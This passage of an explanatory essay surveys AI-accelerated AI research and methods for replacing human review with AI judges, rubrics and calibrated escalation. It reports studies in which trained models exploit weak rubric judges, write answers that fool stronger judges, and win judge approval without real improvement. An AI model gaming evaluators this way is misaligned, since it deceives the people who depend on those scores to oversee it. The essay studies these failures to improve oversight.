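where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that used to go to coding. Kwa finds that the answer barely changes, staying between 2.75 and 2.91, over a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can make up for other work. Allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code brings the estimate down to about 2.5.

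The mathematics assumes that people write extra code only when it is worth their time, and this assumption is weaker than the mathematics itself. Kwa lists several ways it could fail. AI may use more lines for the same function. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers' changes were between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. People may also enjoy producing code with AI, or build things that are barely useful, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. The amount of merged code is only a proxy score for research, because it includes barely useful changes as progress, and these can work perfectly and deserve to pass review.

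Anthropic acknowledges that eight times the code "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March 2026 survey of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was about four times the output they would have without AI, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In the 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, although the tools were much weaker then and the developers had less practice with them.

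More output per researcher doesn't speed up a laboratory's progress by the same factor, because research also needs computing power. Under one estimate that Kwa cites, 2.8 times as much output per researcher would make overall progress only about 1.8 times as fast if computing power stayed the same.

### Progress at two laboratories

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the figures. METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores for Anthropic's models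 on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, or 1.4 times as fast when other developers' models are included. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

The words "well-specified" matter because, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the findings may not apply to more complicated work. On tasks with clear answers, a loop can decide automatically what to accept, so no queue forms. An index made up of these tasks wouldn't show whether models were improving more slowly at work that needs human judgement.

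These measurements are also nearing their upper limit. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete software tasks that take people at least 16 hours, close to the longest it could measure without creating new tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

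According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement that code review has become a bottleneck, because a slow step reduces the benefit of speeding up the others without cancelling it, and Anthropic can make review faster by automating more of it. Outsiders cannot check this, however, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster.

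The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. He may have been using the term loosely, since the article describes it as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug the next models. Faster releases are also compatible with ability improving at a steady rate, because a company can divide the same progress into more releases.

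Even if a laboratory published the share of its code changes that need a person, readers couldn't tell how much people slow it down. Suppose 90% of changes need a person. That person may spend a minute or a day on a change, and the change may never have to wait. If each of those changes takes as much human time as before and the other 10% take none, the same total human time is enough for only about 11% more changes. If AI instead reduces the human time per change from a day to an hour, it is enough for many times more, though 90% still need a person. To show whether people limit its pace, a laboratory would have to publish how much time they spend on each change and how long finished work waits for them.

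### Who should choose the next experiment

Besides reviewing finished work, people still decide which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic calls this research taste and says people have an advantage in it "for now".

To measure how quickly that advantage is shrinking, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

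Anthropic then ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

Neither percentage shows whether models have better judgement than people, because Anthropic selected the moments by how well the person had done. Suppose a person and a model each make the right choice 70% of the time, independently of each other. The model will do better than the person in 70% of the moments where the person chose wrongly, and in none of the moments where the person chose correctly, because it can at most match a correct choice. A fair comparison would need moments picked without looking at what the person did or how it turned out.

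Anthropic says this too, and uses the 129 moments mainly to compare models. Each model faced the same moments, so the rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either number alone. The rise is still imprecise, because with only 129 moments each figure could easily be off by eight points in either direction.

The results also depend on the judge. Anthropic added the 127 strong moments to check for bias, and the low score there rules out a judge that nearly always prefers a model's suggestion, but a smaller bias could remain. Nobody carried out the suggestions, so the judge had to compare the known result of the researcher's choice with a predicted result of the model's, much as Park and Choi's AI judge had to predict visitors' behavior from the text of a web page. When the researcher's path is known to have gone wrong, an untried alternative may look better than it is.

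*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, reports a test of agents on whole research questions. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' own authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers concluded that agents can't yet do open-ended research. Two papers is a small sample, and authors who have spent months on their own answer may undervalue a different one. But the method avoids the main weakness of Anthropic's test, because people who know the problem well judge work that the agents finished. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also answers no, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

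The disagreement is partly about how much research taste matters. Anthropic argues that groundbreaking ideas are years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude does well. It expects progress to keep speeding up even if Claude never develops good research taste, because each person can direct much more work.

But directing more work means making more choices. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue, so even if brilliant ideas are rarely needed, skill in choosing among modest ones is already scarce. The agents in the weak-to-strong project didn't face this problem, because people had already picked the question and the agents could use a score to see which experiments had worked.

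Better research judgement would also shorten the review queue, since a system that chooses its experiments well produces fewer bad candidates. In the invented example, if 20% of candidates were good instead of 10%, reviewers would find 10.6 good ones a day instead of 6.7, with the same filter and the same 20 reviews.

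## Training experiments: replacing human judgement with written criteria and AI judges

Training, like FrontierCode, can rely on judgements that people make in advance. An expert or a strong model writes a rubric listing what a good answer to each question should contain, an AI judge scores every answer against it, and the score becomes the reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how rubrics began as tools for evaluating language models and later became training signals. Rubrics are attractive in fields such as medicine, where programs can't check most answers and training produces too many for people to read.

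### How a judgement becomes a score

Each criterion has a weight, and the judge decides whether the answer meets it:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give a rubric for a question about a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The rubric is theirs, with the weights they used in training, and the two answers are invented:

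| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula for the full dose | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation (780 units in full) | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results correctly | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Interprets one of the test results | 0.3 | No | Yes |
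| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.64** | **1.00** |

Answer B meets every criterion, but it also tells the doctor to inject the other 630 units all at once in the fifth hour, cites a guideline that doesn't exist, and runs to three pages. No criterion covers these faults, so the dangerous answer gets a perfect score.

The judge made no mistake about answer B. The fault is in the rubric. Now suppose answer A says "start with a partial dose" without giving a reason, and the judge credits it with an explanation anyway. Its reward rises to 0.77, and this time the fault is the judge's. In general,

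reward − true quality = (reward − correctly marked score) + (correctly marked score − true quality)

The first bracket is judge error and the second is rubric error. A better judge can reduce only the first.

### The first widely used version

Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. A strong model used each reference answer to write a rubric, with seven or eight criteria on average. Qwen2.5-7B then wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. In one version, the judge marked each criterion separately and a program added up the weights. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single grade from 1 to 10. The single grade worked better overall, though a low grade is harder to trace to a particular fault.

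On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's grades without a rubric. On GPQA's multiple-choice science questions, the advantage was 7%.

A smaller experiment, with 3,500 training questions and 1,000 test questions from HealthBench, compared sources of guidance for the judge:

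| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A model given a reference answer could therefore write rubrics about as useful as those written by people. But somebody still had to supply the expertise in the reference answers, and the score was lower without those answers.

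HealthBench scores also come from an AI judge marking a rubric. Answer B could do well in both training and testing, so these results can't reveal faults that the two kinds of rubric share. GPQA has an answer key, which makes the smaller gain there better evidence. Leaving out all the criteria about pitfalls didn't change the score, which hints at a problem with the criteria themselves. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at anticipating the mistakes an answer might make.

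### One judge in training, three in the test

To measure judge error separately, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical or science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in training, then marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

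Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it, then calculated the share of new credits, by weight, that were wrong.

| Training run | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
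| Medical, strong judge | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak judge | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong judge | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rising share alone doesn't prove that the model was learning to exploit the weak judge, since it would also rise if real improvements became rarer. But in the medical run with the weak judge, the training reward also kept rising while two other scores peaked and then fell. The panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, and the HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score ended at 0.316. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in wrong credits under the weak judge.

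The judges made three kinds of mistake, in similar numbers. They marked a criterion with several parts as met when the answer covered only one, credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the specific one required. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per field. On a 100-point measure of agreement, the panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong judge 80, and the weak judge 75 to 76. The strong judge matched the experts about as closely as the panel members did, so some of its supposedly wrong credits may be the panel's mistakes.

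The study also describes a way to detect a plateau without a panel. The model writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers measure how likely the same model would have been to write those answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In every run, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak judge's reward never indicated when to stop.

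### When the judge is right and the answers get worse

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested for rubric error. They took the medical model trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with the original model's on 500 questions. When the panel had the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When the same three models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also graded each model's answers from 1 to 7:

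| Without the rubric | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The contents of the rubrics suggest a cause. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% rewarded answers for avoiding errors or other unwanted content. Rubric writers can fairly easily list what an answer should mention, but they can't list every way it could mislead. During training, answers nearly tripled in length and contained more incorrect claims. The model met more of the criteria for including content and slightly fewer of the criteria for avoiding unwanted content.

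This evidence is only correlational, because the researchers didn't retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics. They also told the judges that graded without rubrics to count false claims, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes what training had encouraged, so it may have exaggerated the decline. No humans compared the two models' answers. On HealthBench's questions, the overall grade fell by only 0.24.

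Judge error and rubric error also interacted. The strong judge roughly halved the fall in overall quality on medical questions and reduced it from 1.65 to 0.31 points on science questions. But judges without rubrics still preferred the original model in all four runs.

### Improving the criteria

Excessive length is easy to penalize directly in training, but this approach works only for faults that somebody has already noticed. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, answers on a HealthBench test averaged 3,869 characters. Adding a length penalty in training reduced the average to 1,815 characters and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314. The test cut answers off at about 4,000 characters, which could explain some of the improvement.

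Researchers can also check the criteria against experts' judgement before training starts. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, did this for a model that rewrites questions to improve document search. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, then checked on examples set aside for the test that an AI judge using the criteria ranked rewrites as the experts had. Throughout training, the reward combined the judge's score with a measure of whether the search found passages containing the answer.

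This improved two measures of search quality by up to 6% and 6.7% compared with simpler rewards. But the comparison doesn't show how much the experts contributed. The simpler rewards were mostly pass or fail, and only 6.5% of groups of rewrites contained any difference in reward to learn from, compared with 44% for the combined reward. A finely graded reward without expert input might have helped as much. The experiment also used general-knowledge questions with known answers, although the method is meant for fields where answers aren't known.

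Breaking a judgement into a checklist may help training even when it doesn't make the judge more accurate. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge with a checklist was less accurate than specialized scoring models on a standard benchmark, but it trained better models. In another, reversing the rubrics' criteria lowered a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while omitting some criteria did much less damage. However, results from Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that missing criteria can do more harm than a rubric-based score shows.

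### Why nine judges can be worth two votes

Using several judges can reduce judge error, but the benefit depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If three judges each accept 20% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote accepts about 10%, but if they all accept the same wrong answers, the vote still accepts 20%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real judges fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

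effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. With a hundred judges and the same correlation, it would be 2.5, and adding more judges could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. If the judges had made the same number of mistakes independently, the panel would have been right on about 94% of items. Weighting the better judges more heavily, or combining votes in other established ways, recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

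People disagree on many of these items, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that lost the vote. But the panel was also worth only two votes on a benchmark where judges pick the better of two answers. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel shows the same pattern. Its unanimous verdicts scored 80.5 for agreement with the medical experts, while its members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on their own.

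Errors that judges share also weaken evaluations. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained models against judges that reason before grading. The models learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used as the standard.

### Using disagreement as well as votes

Disagreement between judges, where it does occur, can help identify which rewards to distrust. Liu and colleagues first found that results depended heavily on the choice of judge. Training with the same rubrics but five different judges gave HealthBench scores from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. Averaging two judges gave 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 they produced separately.

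Their method makes two changes. The first gives more weight to judges that are more certain of their grades. Each judge grades from 1 to 5, and the researchers use the probability it assigns to each grade to calculate an average grade and a variance. The judge's weight is 1/(1 + variance). Suppose one judge is certain of a 4, while another is split evenly between 2 and 4. The first judge has a weight of 1. The second has an average of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The combined grade is (4 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 1.5, or about 3.7. The second change applies when the judges' average grades differ by more than a set share of the scale, which is 30% for the medical questions. The answer then gets its group's average reward, so the model learns nothing from it.

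With both changes, training with one pair of judges gave a score of 0.364 on HealthBench, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. The result held when a judge from another company graded the answers, but it may still be due to chance. In a test with a different pair, thresholds of 25%, 30% and 35% gave scores of 0.301, 0.330 and 0.273, and using no threshold gave 0.314. The 35% threshold removed only 2% of answers but gave a score four points lower than no threshold, which suggests that scores vary by about that much from one training run to the next. On GPQA, with five runs per method, the improvement over the best single judge was too small to distinguish from chance.

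The method also ignores answers on which one judge correctly notices a danger that the other misses, and it keeps answers on which both make the same mistake. A loop could send the disputed answers to people, but people would never see the answers that both judges got wrong in the same way.

### Training the verifier together with the generator

A fixed judge can fall behind as the model it trains improves. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) alternated between training the ability to write mathematical proofs and the ability to judge them. The proofs were in ordinary language, which a proof checker such as Lean can't read, and a correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning is valid.

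1. **Learn from experts.** Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier learned to list a proof's flaws and predict its score. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's.
2. **Check the criticisms.** A verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws. Experts therefore also graded the verifier's criticisms, and a second verifier learned to imitate those grades. Multiplying the reward by its grade made invented flaws costly.
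3. **Train the generator.** The generator wrote a proof and an assessment of it. The proof's score counted for 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the assessment for 24%.
4. **Label new proofs automatically.** As proofs improved, their errors became harder to spot. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the second verifier checked every reported flaw. If enough criticisms held up, the proof got the lowest score they supported. If none did, it got a 1. The system discarded the remaining cases or sent them to experts.

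The third step rewards the generator for accurately assessing a failed proof. If a proof is worthless, the generator gets a reward of 0 for rating it perfect and 0.24 for correctly explaining what is wrong. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets a reward of 1.

Automatic labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds of training. This was possible because checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. Repeated readings also help. If a single reading finds a certain flaw 30% of the time, eight independent readings all miss it only 6% of the time. But if the verifier never recognizes a flaw, more readings won't help, and the proof will enter the training data as correct.

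Experts confirmed that the finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. The search for these proofs used up to 64 readings of each candidate. These results are good evidence that the final system works, but they don't show how much each part contributed. The average grade for the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the grades came from the same second verifier that had supplied the reward. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but they give no figure.

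*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) continues this approach with a verifier that accepts a proof only if it passes eight separate readings. The verifier did substantially better than GPT-5.5 on held-out proofs. Requiring unanimity reduces false positives but increases false negatives, which is worthwhile when a loop has plenty of candidates. If each reading independently passed half of the flawed proofs and 95% of the correct ones, the verifier would accept 0.4% of the flawed proofs and 66% of the correct ones.

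Similar work on rubrics updates the criteria during training. *EvoRubrics* (2026) argues that fixed criteria become uninformative as the model improves, so it trains a second model to write criteria that distinguish between the current answers. According to *EvoLM* (2026), some such methods still need answer keys or human preferences, but its own method uses neither. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) also adjusts the rubrics during training, and reports gains both in the trained model and in how well the rubrics separate good answers from bad.

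But a criterion can separate answers without measuring anything people care about. For example, "Cites at least three studies" may separate answers well while rewarding invented citations. Experts can point to the faulty step in a proof and usually agree on it, but there is no equally clear standard for good medical advice or a promising research direction. In those fields, criteria that change without any human labels could drift away from what people want.

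### Where the human work goes

Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs used about 12,500 questions, with 16 answers to each question on each of five passes through the data, or about a million answers per run. At one minute per answer, a person would need more than eight years of full-time work to grade them. Writing the rubrics by hand would take about three years at half an hour each, so models usually write them. People then contribute only reference answers and a small number of expert judgements. Bansal and colleagues, for example, used about 100 graded rewrites to guide the scoring of more than 600,000.

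When AI judges grade answers against written rubrics, answers no longer wait for a person during training, but each human judgement matters far more. A reviewer who misjudges one answer adds one error, and the next reviewer may judge a similar answer correctly, whereas a fault in a rubric affects all 80 answers to its question. If every rubric has the same fault, such as giving too little weight to avoiding errors, it affects all million answers and always pushes the model in the same direction. The model can then exploit it, as it can any other systematic error.

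Finding such a fault may take much less work than grading the answers. People could compare the trained and original models' answers without seeing the rubric. If 78% of them preferred the original, as the AI judges did, 50 comparisons would probably be enough. If the two models were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur less than once in 10,000 tries.

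## Designs that use fewer human decisions and make each one better

Fifty human comparisons can reveal a faulty rubric because each one is evidence about a whole training run rather than a single answer. Other designs also try to get more out of each human decision. In escalation, an AI judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to people. In sampling, people judge a random share of the outputs, and their verdicts correct the automatic score for all of them. In provisional acceptance, changes take effect at once, and later evidence determines whether they stay. In assistance, a person still makes the decision, but AI critics or debaters point out faults.

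### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a change has a 0.8 probability of being good, and that a good change adds 1 unit of value while a bad one removes 3. Accepting it without review adds 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 units on average. A perfect reviewer would accept it only if it was good, which raises the average to 0.8. The review therefore adds 0.6 units, and is worthwhile if the effort it takes is valued at less than that.

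In general, let P be the probability that the change is good, g the gain and h the harm. Without a review, the loop either rejects the change and gives up Pg on average, or accepts it and suffers (1−P)h. It should pick the smaller loss, and a perfect review avoids that loss:

value of a perfect review = min(Pg, (1−P)h)

With g = 1 and h = 3:

| Probability that the change is good | Best choice without review | Value of a perfect review |
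|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Accept | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | Accept | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | Either | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | Reject | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | Reject | 0.10 |

If a review costs 0.3, people should review changes that have a probability between 0.3 and 0.9 of being good. The loop can accept anything above that range and reject anything below it.

Real reviewers make mistakes, so their reviews are worth less. Suppose they approve 68% of good changes and 10% of bad ones, as in the earlier queue example before reviewers began to hurry. For the change with P = 0.8, the expected value with review is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.48. That is only 0.28 more than accepting the change unread, so the most effort worth spending on a review falls by about half.

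Each review also takes time the reviewer could have used for other work. A team with time for 20 reviews a day should review the changes where a review is worth the most per minute, and have the loop accept or reject the rest automatically. This prevents a queue, but more mistakes get through than if someone read every change.

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of P. If an AI judge reports 0.95 when the true probability is 0.8, the calculated value of the review is 0.15 instead of 0.6, so the loop skips it.

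### Letting a judge decide only when it is confident

LLM judges are often overconfident. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 pick the better of two chatbot answers and compared the probability it gave its choice with how often people agreed. On one dataset, the two differed by about 22 percentage points on average. The gap fell to about 10 points when they prompted the model to imitate five different annotators, using a few of each annotator's past choices, and averaged the results. With this method, confidence is low when the imitated annotators disagree.

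A better measure of confidence still doesn't say how confident is confident enough. Jung and colleagues set that threshold with a calibration set, which is a few hundred cases that people have already judged:

1. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each case.
2. Starting from a very strict threshold, the method counts how often the verdicts above it differ from people's.
3. It calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, since a small sample can look good by luck.
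4. It lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the upper limit passes the rate that the user will tolerate.

Here is an invented example with 500 labelled cases and a target of 85% agreement, so that the judge may disagree with people on at most 15% of the cases it decides:

| Confidence required | Cases decided | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 18 | 9.0% | 12% |
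| 0.8 | 300 | 34 | 11.3% | 14% |
| 0.7 | 380 | 53 | 13.9% | 16.5% |

The method picks 0.8 because the true rate at 0.7 could easily be above 15%, even though the observed rate is below it. The upper limits here allow a 10% chance of error, so the method guarantees that, for at least 90% of the calibration sets that people might have labelled, the judge will agree with people on at least 85% of the cases it decides.

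In the experiments, the judge was a chain of three models. Cheap models went first, and GPT-4 judged only the cases where their confidence was too low. On real conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two answers, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the chain decided 63% of the cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When Jung and colleagues used GPT-4 and chose the threshold from the observed rate, without the upper limit, GPT-4 decided almost as many cases but met the target in only 54% of splits.

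Nobody judged the other 37% of cases. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a similar judge that searches the web when it is unsure and flags any cases it still doubts for human review, but its evaluation leaves out the flagged cases. So neither study measured how well the judge and human reviewers perform together. The leftover cases are probably harder than average for people too. When Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions per case, an average of 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on cases the judge had decided, compared with 82% on cases it had left undecided. People who take over 37% of the cases may therefore need more than 37% of the original time, and their verdicts will be less reliable.

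The guarantee also did worse in a later test. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) used newer judges and its own confidence measure, with the same 500 labels and the same 90% guarantee. Its best method met the target in 94.8% of runs on one dataset but only 51.6% on another. Each run measured agreement on a limited test sample, so chance can explain a small shortfall, but probably not one this large.

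### Where the guarantee stops protecting a loop

Agreement counts acceptances and rejections together, but a loop's results depend mostly on what it accepts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are good, and the judge accepts 50 good ones and 50 bad ones. It agrees with people on 900 candidates, or 90%, but half of what the loop keeps is bad. A loop should therefore calibrate its acceptances separately, counting only accepted cases in the table above.

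A more serious limitation is that the proof assumes new cases resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tried a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The judge decided slightly fewer cases but still met its target more than 90% of the time. However, the test did not include chatbots trained to get the judge's approval.

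A self-improving loop shifts its outputs toward whatever the judge accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge, mentioned earlier, that missed far more wrong answers when they came from a stronger generator. In the driving experiments by Huang and colleagues, the learned critic's false positive rate rose from 16% to 38% in Boston, the city the loop never trained on. Suppose half of all candidates are good, and a judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of its acceptances are right. If its false positive rate grew by the same factor as the critic's, to 23%, only 80% would be right, and the judge's own output would not reveal the change.

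Exploitable errors are the worst case for this design. If training finds an output that the judge wrongly accepts with high confidence, no person reviews it. Labels from escalated cases can't reveal the error, because they cover only cases where the judge's confidence was low. The loop needs fresh labels for a random sample of its current outputs, including confident acceptances. At 500 labels per round, 20 rounds would take 10,000 labels.

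### Correcting an automatic score with a random sample

Random checks can also correct an automatic score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small set of trusted measurements with a large set of machine predictions. Applied to a loop, the estimate of average quality is

estimate = average AI score on the unchecked outputs + average of (person's score − AI's score) on the checked ones

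If the judge is too generous, the second part is negative and lowers the estimate. On average, the estimate equals the result people would have reached by judging everything, however biased the judge is. A better judge only makes the estimate more precise.

Suppose an AI judge approves 80% of 10,000 outputs, and people check a separate random sample of 400. In the sample, the judge approves 320 and people approve 280. They disagree on 80 outputs, with the judge alone approving 60 of them and people alone approving 20. The correction is (280 − 320)/400 = −10 points, so the estimate is 70%. Its 95% margin of error is

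1.96 × √(variance of the differences / 400 + variance of the AI scores / 10,000)

The differences have a variance of 0.19 and the AI scores one of 0.16, which gives a margin of 4.3 points.

That is a poor result for 10,000 automatic verdicts, because the 400 human verdicts alone would give a margin of 4.5 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the AI scores by a weight. Any weight chosen in advance keeps the estimate unbiased, and the best weight never makes it less precise than the human verdicts alone. In this example the best weight is about 0.54 and the margin falls to 3.9 points, as if people had checked 520 outputs instead of 400. If the judge disagreed with people on only 20 of the 400, with the disagreements split in similar proportions, the margin would be 2.4 points. People alone would have to check over 1,400 outputs to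 match that.

Preference judgements are usually closer to the poor case. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 picked the same answer as people in 68% of comparisons. If each answer was equally likely to win and the errors were balanced, using that judge would help at most as much as collecting about 15% more human labels.

### A judge that is no better than the model it judges

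*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method of combining its verdicts with human labels can save more than half of the labels, however many verdicts are available. This limit matters especially for self-improvement. The proof covers pass-or-fail scores, and a slightly weaker version covers graded ones. The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the true ones. With unlimited automatic scores, n human labels are as informative as n/(1−ρ²) labels used alone. When the judge is no more accurate than the model, ρ² is at most one half, so this at most doubles the effective number of labels. In the paper's experiments, savings were larger only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

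A loop that succeeds moves toward this limit, because its generator catches up with its judge. Without any human labels, the judge can then give the worse of two versions a higher score. For example, suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, each with two possible answers, and a model's score is the number of its answers that match the judge's. The current model gets the same 80 right and 10 more. It also matches the judge on the 10 questions they both get wrong, so it scores 80 + 10 = 90. A better version gets 95 right, including the same 80, but scores only 80 + 5 = 85 because it shares fewer of the judge's mistakes.

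Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens for two-answer questions when every model under test correctly answers all the questions that the judge does. They also illustrate it on a multiple-choice benchmark, where they used GPT-4's answers as the key to score hypothetical models made by correcting some of Claude's mistakes. Although GPT-4 was right 84% of the time, it ranked these models badly. Ranking two models that are two points apart using only a judge's scores, with no other assumptions, would require the judge to agree with the truth more than 99% of the time.

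Human judgements on a sample of outputs fix the ranking, because in the example they add 0 points to the current model's score and 10 to the better model's. They can also reveal a plateau. If the judge's approval rate climbs from 80% to 88% over several rounds while the corrected estimate stays at 70%, the loop is learning to win the judge's approval without improving the outputs.

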